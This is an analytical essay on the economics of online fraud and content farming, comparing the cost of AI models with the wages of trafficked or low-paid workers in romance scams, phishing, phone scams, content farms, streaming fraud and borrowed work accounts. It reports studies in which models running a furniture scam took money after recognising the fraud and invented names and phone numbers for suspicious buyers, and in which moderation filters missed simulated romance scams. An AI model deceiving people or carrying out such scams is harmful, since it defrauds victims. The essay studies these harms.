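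Pay on microtask sites gives a rough idea of what people might accept for accounts and personal information. In the month that Yeung and colleagues observed, 50 sets of tasks required workers to open accounts and hand them over, for an average of 80 cents each. Another 422 involved giving personal information, for an average of 44 cents. Of those 422, about 3% required a photo of an identity document, about 1% required workers to complete the identity checks that financial firms use, and one required bank details. This is evidence of demand more than of supply, because it doesn't show how many workers sent their documents. Some of these employers also seem to have wanted sign-up bonuses, not identities.

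Designers could make credentials harder to lend by letting people cancel one and get a replacement, so that a buyer never knows how long a purchase will last. That would hurt someone who spends months building up an account, but not a spammer who needs a credential for a day. Designers could also issue separate credentials for each country, as phone networks in effect do. Someone who needed an American credential would then have to find a willing American, much as people who rent accounts to get better-paid work have to find an owner in the right country.

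A third option is to check regularly that the original person is still there. If the checks take ten minutes a week, or nearly nine hours a year, they would add about $3.25 a year to the cost of borrowing a credential from someone who earns $3 a day. For an honest user whose time is worth $30 an hour, the same checks would cost $260 a year.

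## Scams that depend on conversation

Some frauds need somebody to talk to the victim for days or weeks. In a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, a stranger builds an online relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. Fifteen minutes a day on one target for a month adds up to 7.5 hours, which costs $22.50 at $3 an hour and $225 at $30, and many targets never pay. Operators have therefore looked for victims with a lot to lose and for very cheap labour. They found much of that labour in scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run online scams. According to INTERPOL, scam centres worldwide now involve hundreds of thousands of people.

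### Who does the talking

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this work, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

Low-level workers message large numbers of strangers and find out each person's job, family, savings and investing experience. Teams drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps raising doubts, which is the filtering Herley described, done by hand. The workers then chat with the rest every day for weeks or months, using an invented identity and mostly following scripts. Once a victim trusts them, they have to hand that person over to a specialist, who gets the money from the victim.

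In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% did the first two jobs. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. Insiders elsewhere described the same split between junior and senior staff, but the percentages come only from this division.

The other inputs were cheap. One survivor said a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. Profiles on dating and social media sites, often set up with somebody's identity documents, cost $70 to $100 each.

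From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to make drafts more fluent, translate messages and suggest replies based on the chat so far. A minority described trials of further automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam, or even a trust-building stage, that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

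### A week of chat with a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

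Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) did what the AI asked and four (18%) did what the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

A gap of six people is small, and chance alone would produce one at least this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app and had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve that app. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from a better pitch.

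The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal duties. Experienced scammers who face punishment for missing a quota might do much better. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the trial can't show whether an AI would hold the interest of a stranger who is free to stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest, but scammers lose most people for the same reasons. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the remaining 22 correctly named it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, although some volunteers may have had some suspicion at the time.

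The trial makes it likely that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly chat for a week about as well as an amateur. Cost is the next question, because a fraudster would accept a model that is no better than the workers if it is cheaper.

### Three turns and a delivery fee

Squire's furniture experiment involves a much shorter scam. In the median conversation that ended in payment, the buyer paid on the third turn, and the models cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

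Of the 1,200 conversations, 61% ended in payment, but the same model played both buyer and seller, so that figure doesn't separate the seller's skill from the buyer's gullibility. The instructions also told the buyer that it was in a simulation, which may have made it more cooperative. The experiment does measure whether models will run such a scam and how much it costs to run.

Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Their private reasoning was not always readable, but in 133 conversations the seller had recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway. When suspicious buyers asked who they were dealing with, some models made up a name or a phone number. Kimi, a Chinese model, invented a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with these buyers and got paid all 16 times.

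Other models protected the buyer without refusing. Muse often dropped its role to warn the buyer. Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing, and each payment it did take cost the scammer about 13 cents. But a scammer can choose DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen or GLM, which each cost less than half a cent per payment, so refusals by the more careful models hardly raise the scammer's costs.

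Refusals are even less likely in the trust-building stage of a romance scam, because friendly chat gives a model no reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them, though one of the filters flagged 98% of simulated tax scams.

### Why the two studies disagree about cost

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that human workers were cheaper than models, while Squire found that a model could complete a scam for pennies. Both claims can be right, because the scams differ in length, the prices date from different years, and a worker in a scam compound talks to many targets at once.

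In the furniture scam, if a worker spends two minutes typing during a three-turn conversation and deals with other buyers in between, the average cost of 1.5 cents gives a threshold wage of 45 cents an hour. The cheapest model, at 0.1 cents, gives 3 cents an hour. Even these figures are too high, because Squire's costs cover both sides of the chat and a scammer pays only for the seller's. Real scams take longer. Satyam and colleagues cite a study of live email scams in which the scammer took 10.3 turns on average to reveal payment details. But a longer chat also takes more of the worker's time, so the threshold rises much less than the cost.

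Gressel and colleagues don't report what their AI agent cost to run. A rough estimate assumes that it sends each person 40 replies a day and reads about 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier chat before each one. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each reply costs about 1 cent, and a day of chat with one person costs about 40 cents.

*US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation published in the Altoona Mirror, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Compound workers work 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025). At 100 people over a 14-hour shift, each person gets an average of 8.4 minutes. A model doing the same work at early 2025 prices would have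 cost $40 a shift, or $2.86 an hour.

Prices have since fallen, and cheaper models have become good enough to consider. In Squire's experiment, 120 conversations cost $2.03 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a successor to the model that Gressel and colleagues used, and at most 9 cents with DeepSeek. Buyers paid DeepSeek more often than Claude. If DeepSeek also cost 1/22 as much for romance chat, the $40 shift would cost about $1.80.

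| Conversation | Worker's time | Model's cost | Threshold wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture scam, average of ten models, 2026 | 2 minutes | 1.5 cents | $0.45 |
| Furniture scam, cheapest model, 2026 | 2 minutes | 0.1 cents | $0.03 |
| One day of romance chat, early 2025 prices | 8.4 minutes | 40 cents | $2.86 |
| One day of romance chat, cheapest model, 2026 | 8.4 minutes | 1.8 cents | $0.13 |

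The figures in the two romance rows depend on uncertain assumptions. Companies that sell models often charge less for text that a model has already read, so a careful engineer could have paid well under $40 in 2025. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek can keep up a relationship for a month. Insiders said that managers banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, though a group could run a downloaded copy on its own computers or use a cheap American model. Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, cost about a seventh as much as Sonnet, which would put the threshold at around 38 cents.

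### What forced labour costs

A trafficked worker who cannot leave costs the operator whatever it spends on recruitment, food, housing, guards and bribes, regardless of what the worker could earn elsewhere.

Few of these costs are public. VOD, a Cambodian news outlet, found 125 online adverts for what appeared to be trafficked people, some priced as low as about $2,000, though it was unclear how many of the people had agreed to go. *Royal Government Vows to Combat Online Scams to Protect Country's Reputation*, from the Cambodian state news agency AKP, describes a young Indonesian who was promised $800 a month but received less than $200 after deductions for travel, food and lodging. He would not say exactly what the work was.

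Suppose an operator pays $2,000 for a worker who stays six months, or $333 a month, plus $200 a month in wages. At 420 hours a month, that worker costs $1.27 an hour. If the deductions reflect real spending, so that the operator spends the full $800 a month on top of the purchase price, the figure is $2.70. Both are below the $2.86 an hour that a model would have cost in early 2025, which fits what insiders said. Guards and bribes would raise the labour cost and might push it above the model's, so this is weaker support for the insiders' accounts than it seems.

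At 13 cents an hour, the model would be cheaper than even a worker whom the operator has already bought. Replacing that worker would save only wages, food and guarding, because the purchase price is already spent, but the $200 in wages alone comes to 48 cents an hour. An operator might still keep the worker for other tasks, such as opening accounts or appearing on video.

AI can also make forced labour cheaper. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit networks, examines software that scammers used in Myanmar and the Philippines. One product took random screenshots of workers' screens and used more than 20 AI models to report on their behaviour. It could also track the mood of victims' replies, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. With such a tool, a manager needs fewer supervisors to watch the same number of workers.

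Managers use general chatbots for similar purposes. A scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write messages to victims and to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Some of the network's conversations mentioned escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts.

Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, reports that people increasingly apply for scam jobs voluntarily, out of desperation or for the pay. Operators who hire willing workers have to offer them at least as much as they could get elsewhere, so a cheap AI model should be more attractive to these operators than to those who hold captives.

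### How far the compounds have automated

Reporting from 2026 describes scam operations that still use many workers, now with much better tools. Koorimannil's records show that he targeted about 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in one month. Over 420 hours, that is about 30 seconds per person, so he could have had a real conversation with only a small fraction of them. His instructions were to make each victim fall in love within four days. His software ran on American AI models, and supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks.

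First contact is the stage closest to full automation. In Ang (2025), *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*, the researcher Ling Li says that AI already writes and sends the opening messages in some centres. Li also co-wrote the interview study, so this does not independently confirm its findings. Di Girolamo found products that offered automated replies across 15 messaging platforms, and a role-play chatbot that could help a poorly educated worker pass as a specialist. The existence of these products does not show how many compounds use them.

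None of these accounts describes a long scam run entirely by software. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that the industry was moving towards having no human scammers, but this was a forecast. Recent recruitment suggests that scam operations still want human workers. In late October 2026, an advert on a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for night shifts in Pakistan, apparently making video calls to victims. That is $11 to $14 an hour if the 12-hour shifts run every day.

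Scammers pay these high wages even though they can already change their faces on video. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds routinely used face-swapping for short calls, and an analyst in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) describes men turning themselves into beautiful women on screen. If software did this well enough for every victim, nobody would pay $11 an hour for a real person. Machines probably still do live video badly, and its price has stayed high while the price of text has collapsed.

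Outsiders can't tell from the messages whether people or AI wrote them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) studied mobile messaging scams that people had reported on Reddit. More than 95% of the messages resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. A model rewording one script would produce this pattern, but so would hundreds of workers loosely following the same script. The study could not distinguish the two or estimate AI's share.

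Automation would not necessarily free the people inside the compounds. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at INTERPOL, told Ang that criminal groups would use their trafficking networks for something else. Li worries that foreign governments would lose interest in the compounds once fewer of their own citizens were trapped there.

### Personalised phishing and phone calls

In personalised phishing, most of the labour comes before the first message, when somebody has to learn about the target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could take over that work. They sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The share of recipients who clicked on a link was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails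 that a person had checked. The human check therefore made almost no difference, although the groups were small.

A later test got far fewer clicks. For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The volunteers were different and the emails weren't tailored to each person in the same way, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI phishing got worse. The difference does show that a click rate from one trial is a poor guide to the next. After a click, the thief still has to get a password and move the money.

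The cost comparison depends less on such details. If a person needs half an hour to research a target and write the email, and a model does both for 5 cents, the person is cheaper only at a wage below 10 cents an hour. Almost no one who can write a convincing email in the victim's language works for that little.

Voice is more expensive than text. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, built agents that carried out phone scams from start to finish, with the researchers playing gullible victims. The agents succeeded 36% of the time, at about 75 cents per success. If speech now costs 5 cents a minute, a 17-minute technical support scam call would cost 85 cents, and an agent would be cheaper than any caller paid more than $3 an hour. That includes a caller in Chicago but not the average Filipino employee, who earned about $2. At 2 cents a minute,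 the threshold would fall to $1.20 and the agent would be cheaper than the Filipino caller too. Calls in which a cloned voice poses as a grandchild who needs money are much shorter, so speech costs hardly matter.

### Which conversations start to pay

Cheap conversation helps most in scams where wages used to use up the money coming in. Short scams for small sums are the clearest example, and the furniture scam shows that the software for them exists. They need only a model that doesn't refuse, an account and a way to collect $35.

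Long grooming for small sums would be newer. The next table gives the share of targets who would have to pay for a scam with a month of daily chat to break even. It assumes that each target takes 4.2 hours of a worker's time over the month, based on Koorimannil's pace, and that cashing out takes 30% of the proceeds. It also adds $1 per conversation for other costs, which is the cost per person of an $85 profile that reaches 85 people before the platform closes it.

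| Sum taken from a victim | Forced worker at $1.27 an hour | Worker at $3 an hour | Worker at $30 an hour | Cheapest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9% | 19% | Never pays | 2.2% |
| $500 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 36% | 0.4% |
| $5,000 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

If 3% of people would pay $100 after a month of conversation, a scammer would lose $4.23 per conversation using forced workers and make 56 cents using the model. Most people would drop out well before then, which would lower the cost of both methods. Nobody has measured what share of strangers would pay.

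These small, slow scams depend on software handling the last stage too. If a specialist on $10 an hour spends five hours on each victim, the $50 in wages takes most of the $70 left from a $100 payment. Insiders considered that stage too important to automate, and managers gave it to their best people. The models in Squire's experiment asked for money on their own, but they asked for a delivery fee rather than an investment. Taking small sums also adds work to the cash-out, since it takes fifty payments of $100 to bring in what one victim might lose in a single $5,000 transfer.

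Scams that take large sums were already profitable with human workers. Suppose 1% of people in the table's last row pay. Each conversation then brings in $35 after the cash-out, of which $5.33 covers a forced worker's time. Switching to the model would save $4.79 per conversation, but the scam would earn less if the model's success rate were below about 0.86%. A compound that takes thousands of dollars from each victim therefore has reason to wait until it is sure that a model persuades people as well as its workers do. A newcomer with no workers has less reason to wait. According to an investigator quoted by Le, a 15-person operation in Vietnam costs less than $4,000 to start, and someone who lets a model do most of the talking could begin with far fewer people.

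## Content farming for foreign audiences

A content farm produces large volumes of cheaply made material to earn advertising or platform payments. Like a scam call centre, it can have its staff in a poor country and its audience in a rich one. But it only needs people to watch, read or listen. The audience usually loses no money, and much of the work is legal.

### What a viewer is worth

Pay by location means that the rate depends on the country of the worker or the audience. For most content farms, the audience's country matters more. Advertisers pay more to reach people who can afford to buy more, so a thousand views from Britain usually earn more than a thousand from Pakistan.

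YouTube's help page *Understand ad revenue analytics* defines CPM as what advertisers pay to show an advert 1,000 times. RPM is what the creator receives per 1,000 views after YouTube takes its share, including views with no advert. CPM varies between countries because advertisers choose where their adverts appear and compete harder for some audiences than for others. The page gives no rates for individual countries.

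Pinterest, an image-sharing site, earned $9.41 per user in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2025, $1.59 in Europe and 27 cents in the rest of the world, according to Zacks, an investment research firm. The North American figure is about 35 times the lowest one, but users there may also spend more time on the site and see more adverts, so the gap per view could be much smaller. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani who makes his living from social media payments, told the BBC that Western views were worth eight times as much as Asian ones.

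Some platforms also tie payment to the creator's country. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of influencers who promote a favourable view of China, describes TikTok's conditions for payment. An account must be based in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, France or Brazil, and have over 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Journalists have reported payments of 50 cents to $1 per thousand views. Someone in Lahore with a million British viewers a month would earn nothing from this scheme. Facebook's owner, Meta, does pay creators in Pakistan, through an invitation-only scheme.

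### One payout in two countries

Rahman said that a Facebook page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if its posts appealed to viewers in Britain, the United States and Europe. If the owner posts ten times a day and spends 32 minutes on each post, that is 160 hours of work in a 30-day month, at $6.25 an hour. In 2023 the average employee earned about $2 an hour in the Philippines and nearly $20 in Britain, so the page would pay more than three times the average Philippine wage but less than a third of the British one.

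In an AFP report published by CP24 (2025), Martin Degeling of the non-profit AI Forensics said the money from real pages would not be a sustainable income in Europe or the United States, but that in poorer countries "you can live off that".

The next table assumes that AI shortens the work and the page still earns $1,000. The last two columns give the payout at which the owner would do no better than the average employee, ignoring the cost of the tools.

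| Time per post | Hours a month | Pay per hour | Payout that matches the Filipino wage | Payout that matches the British wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 160 | $6.25 | $316 | $3,150 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | $40 | $49 | $492 |
| 1 minute | 5 | $200 | $10 | $98 |

At five minutes a post, the page pays better than the average job in Britain too, so AI should attract new producers in rich countries. Their advantage may not last, because people don't spend more hours on Facebook when it has more pages, so each new page takes views from the others. As payouts fell, the Briton would give up at $492 a month, while the Filipino could carry on down to $49. Low wages would still help producers stay, but the gap between the two would be about $440 a month per page, compared with $2,800 before. The tools cost the same in both countries, so paying for them would leave that gap unchanged in dollars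 but make it smaller in proportion. At one minute a post, a $20 subscription would raise the minimum payout from $10 to $30 for the Filipino and from $98 to $118 for the Briton, who would then need four times as much instead of ten.

The example also assumes that the page succeeds, and most pages probably don't. Even among influencers who met TikTok's conditions, *Foreign influencer operations* puts median earnings at $400 to $800 a month. If one page in five reaches $1,000 and the rest earn nothing, the average payout is $200. Someone who spends 32 minutes on each post would then make $1.25 an hour, less than the average Filipino earns, while someone who spends five minutes would make $8 an hour. AI therefore makes it worthwhile to start pages even if most of them fail.

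### Facebook pages run from abroad

404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024) traced a wave of bizarre AI images to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines whom Facebook was paying. In one Hindi tutorial, Gyan Abhishek shows a page of AI-generated houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He says its traffic comes mainly from the United States, where advertisers pay a very high price per thousand views, so the page can earn more from fewer views. According to Gizmodo's summary of the investigation, creators posted dozens of images a day, hoping for an invitation to Facebook's bonus scheme.

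Abhishek also says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, which is hard to believe as a typical rate. People who teach others to make money online have a reason to exaggerate. In 2025 the BBC found an account that appeared to have 1.2 billion views in four months. Its owner, listed as living in Pakistan, claimed $20,000 in earnings from several schemes. If both figures cover the same posts, that is less than 2 cents per thousand views. The BBC could not verify any creator's earnings.

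The accounts in the BBC's investigation had moved on to posting fake photographs of Holocaust victims, and some history pages posted more than 50 times a day. Making 50 posts takes one person just over four hours at five minutes each, but at 32 minutes each it would take three people working about nine hours each.

Other creators took up British politics. *Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, describes more than 100 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka that had 1.6 million followers and pushed anti-migrant messages to British users, seemingly only for money. Geeth Sooriyapura, the man at the centre of the network, claims to have made $300,000 from Facebook pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. At Rahman's rate of $1,000 a month for 300,000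 followers, earning that much from 1.6 million followers would take nearly five years. The claim is possible but more plausible if some of the money came from elsewhere, and Sooriyapura also charges for tutorials. He said he targets old people because they dislike immigrants, according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). DeSmog found similar pages about energy policy, one of which appeared in a Sooriyapura tutorial, although it is unclear who runs them.

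The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of one producer, a man in Pakistan who said he earned about $1,500 a month from Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. Its posts included an AI video of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in Islamic dress calling Britain a Muslim country. The man said that AI had produced the videos and the page's name, and that his English was too poor to understand the videos. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues to their meaning.

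He did not need good English to run the page. AI therefore opens the work to people whose other options pay less than those of fluent English speakers, and they will accept smaller payouts. His TikTok account had only 11,000 followers, and TikTok does not pay creators in Pakistan. A single case proves little, but he may well have put more effort into platforms that paid.

These pages have moved from pictures to video. Daily Mirror (2026), a Sri Lankan newspaper, reports on a BBC Panorama investigation into dozens of connected Facebook and Instagram accounts that shared fake videos showing Britain in decline. One page, "Great British People", claimed to be in Yorkshire but was reportedly run by someone in Sri Lanka. Its video of an elderly man crying about his pension drew more than 1.3 million views.

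### Accounts that X's labels exposed

In November 2025 X, formerly Twitter, began showing the country or region where each account seems to be based. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) found that an account called @American appeared to be in Pakistan, and that several accounts posing as Trump-supporting women were in Thailand. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* traced "Ivanka News" to Nigeria and "Barron Trump News" to Macedonia. Ortutay (2025) reported the same pattern for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA*. Oman Observer's *Based in US or Nigeria?* reported that influential pro-Trump accounts posing as American had spread 31 false claims in 15 months.

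Any single label could be wrong. X warned that recent travel could affect the labels, and it soon withdrew the information on where accounts were created because some of it was inaccurate. The broad pattern is better supported, since several news organisations found it and a large study has since examined it.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and showed an interest in its politics. X's location labels contradicted that claim for half of them, most often placing them in Nigeria. Before the labels appeared, these accounts posted more about cryptocurrency, and more scam-related and misleading content, than accounts whose labels matched their claims, but they did not lean measurably further left or right.

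Over the next 14 weeks, the labels reduced posting by the misplaced accounts by 13.1% relative to the other group. Posting fell by 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but did not fall measurably for those in Europe, where more of the misplaced accounts may belong to Americans who have moved. Readers reacted to each post about as much as before, probably because X shows the label on the profile rather than beside the post.

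404 Media attributes foreign-run political accounts almost entirely to platform payments, while Axios says only that the payments could be a motive. The study gives 404 Media's explanation limited support. Misplaced accounts were less likely to have a verified badge, which comes with a paid subscription, and X paid only subscribers when it began sharing its revenue. Many of these accounts were therefore probably not earning anything from X, and some may have been looking for customers or victims. Accounts with a badge cut their posting by 4%, while those without one cut theirs by 21.4%. An account that earns money from views loses little if readers don't notice the label. A scammer who relies on seeming to be a fellow American has more to lose, and accounts that had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency cut back more.

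### When cheap content becomes fraud

Content is not fraudulent merely because it is poor or made with AI. Meta told reporters in 2024 that it encourages creators to use AI tools for high-quality content within its rules, Sherwood News reported. When an advert appears beside an AI-generated picture of a rooster-shaped house, the advertiser still reaches a real person in Ohio, who loses only a little time.

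Posing as someone else is deceptive, but it doesn't always cheat anyone out of money. Meta told the BBC that the Holocaust images did not break its content policies. It removed the pages because their owners had broken its rules against impersonation and trading pages. Some of the pages had earlier posed as American fire departments. "Great British People" misled its readers about who ran it, but its advertisers presumably reached British viewers.

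Fake listening is fraud because somebody collects royalties for music that nobody heard. Streaming services divide a pool of royalties according to use, so fake plays take money from real artists, as the law firm Venable (2026) points out. Suppose a service has $1 million to divide among 100 million plays, or 1 cent a play. If a fraudster's software adds 2 million fake plays, the service still pays out $1 million, but the fraudster collects about $19,600 of it and every other rights holder is paid about 2% less.

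Music-streaming fraud needs hardly any labour because software plays the songs and AI can now supply them for almost nothing. Low wages therefore give a fraudster in Lahore little advantage over one in London.

### Is attention the real limit?

One objection to everything above is that content was never scarce. Earnings are limited by the number of people who see the content, and AI does not increase that number. Figures from the French streaming service Deezer allow a rough test, because Deezer tries to detect every fully AI-generated track. In the next table, the 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the 2026 figures come from a Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

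| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded per day | 50,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | 34% | over 50% on peak days |
| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent | up to 70% | up to 85% (in 2025) |
| Honest AI streams as a share of all streams | 0.15% | 0.15–0.45% |

The objection looks strong. AI supplies about half of the new music on busy days but well under 1% of honest listening, if fraud is as high as Deezer's upper figures. Uploads grew by about 80% in 11 months, while AI's share of honest listening may have tripled or not grown at all.

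However, this comparison may make AI music look less popular than it is. New tracks compete with all older music, so new human music must also have a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, where many listeners find new music, so AI music's low share of streams partly reflects that policy.

AI music may reach more listeners on other services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist of hundreds is very little listening, and people who switch services may not be typical, but the figure suggests that AI music can reach an audience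 when a service doesn't restrict it.

Deezer also sells its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI music. Even so, its count could be too low. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could detect only songs from certain generators, although Deezer says it has since got better at recognising others.

Attention probably limits what an honest producer can earn, and AI increases competition for it. But a producer with very low costs can earn a living from a small audience. In the Facebook example, the Filipino owner who spends five minutes on each post needs only a twentieth of the original payout to match an average wage. The shortage of listeners also gives people with thousands of unheard songs a reason to fake an audience, and Deezer believes that most AI tracks are uploaded for that purpose.

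### What changes to the rules have done

In 2025, Deezer began labeling AI music and excluding it from recommendations. It also doesn't pay royalties on streams it finds to be manipulated, whether or not AI made the music. AI uploads still rose from 10,000 tracks a day in January 2025 to 60,000 a year later. They reached 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and nearly 90,000 by October. Uploads might have grown faster without the rules, but the rules did not make uploading pointless.

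In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). It has not stopped paying for AI music altogether, and says that doing so would need careful thought. Uploaders lose almost nothing when an unplayed track is deleted, because it wasn't earning.

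Withholding royalties hurts fraudsters more, but how much depends on what the service withholds. Suppose a track costs 10 cents to make and upload, and each play earns 1 cent. If the service catches 95% of fake plays and withholds payment only for those, the fraudster recovers the cost after 200 fake plays, which software can produce very cheaply, and profits after that. If the service instead cancels all of an uploader's earnings when it finds fraud, catching a small share of the fake plays could be enough to make the scheme lose money. But honest musicians whose songs attracted fake plays from a stranger's software would also lose all their earnings, so the service would need a reliable way to tell who was responsible.

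## Posing as a worker from a richer country

Online work, including microtasks and preparing data for AI, often pays according to where the worker lives. Mushro (2025) reports in *From Double to Triple Burden* that a recording of Spanish speech from Spain can pay over three times as much as one from Latin America. A worker who uses the identity of someone in a richer country can therefore earn much more for the same work.

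### The market in work accounts

Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, pays people around the world to write and check training data for AI models. It bases their pay on local wages. New workers confirm a phone number, submit identity and tax documents, and receive an account through which they get tasks and payment. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in these accounts.

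Reporters posing as a Spanish resident heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the resident's name. He said he got ten accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID.

An account's value depends on its country. One seller wanted $25 for an Indian account, which few people would buy because Indian pay rates are so low. Another wanted $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour.

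Other owners keep their accounts and hire a "tasker" to do the work. The reporters posed as a Romanian owner and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya responded, and one said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. On an account that pays $35 an hour, the tasker would get between $14 and $17.50, and the owner would keep the rest. Mushro cites reports of workers in Kenya and Nigeria earning less than $2 an hour for making chatbots safer, so even the smaller share is about seven times what comparable lawful work paid.

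Buyers are easy to cheat because they can hardly complain to Outlier. After the reporters paid the $70, the seller demanded another $30 and then another $50. The reporters stopped after paying $100 and never got the account. The low price was a warning, since an owner who can collect $17.50 for every hour someone else works has little reason to sell for $70, unless the platform is about to close the account. But the risk can still look sensible to a buyer. Ten hours of work at $35 bring in $330 more than ten hours at $2, so paying $70 is worthwhile on average if more than about one seller in five delivers.

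### The deception and the pay gap

Some of the taskers seem to be skilled and do the work themselves. One said he worked on maths, chemistry and biology tasks, and another specialised in mathematical problems and had used an Italian account. The screenshots they sent as proof show access to an account but not the quality of the work.

AlgorithmWatch blames the pay gap for the arrangement and calls it colonial, because Europeans collect money for their residency while taskers do all the work. Some taskers also cannot get an account honestly. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, closed its business in Kenya in March 2024, so its former workers there needed borrowed accounts to continue.

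Lower pay is part of the reason these jobs reach poorer countries. A company that had to pay $35 an hour everywhere might hire mostly in the countries where its clients are. But the deception also harms others. Tasks are scarce, so someone who works on a borrowed Canadian account takes work from an honest Canadian, and clients can't tell who is seeing their material. Some people in these groups are plainly criminals, and one invited the reporters to join a credit card fraud.

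The harm to the client depends on what they are paying for. A correct solution to a maths problem is worth the same from Nairobi as from Milan, so a tasker who supplies one does the client little harm, and the dispute is mainly about how the platform, the owner and the tasker divide the money. The harm is greater when the client wants a recording of a Madrid accent, because they are paying for the speaker's origin.

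### Remote jobs held from North Korea

Small tasks require little contact with the client, but a salaried job requires interviews, fluent messages and months of acceptable work. AI now helps with all three. The best-documented case is North Korean IT workers, who pose as people in other countries to get remote jobs. Sanctions prohibit American companies from hiring them, so they cannot apply honestly.

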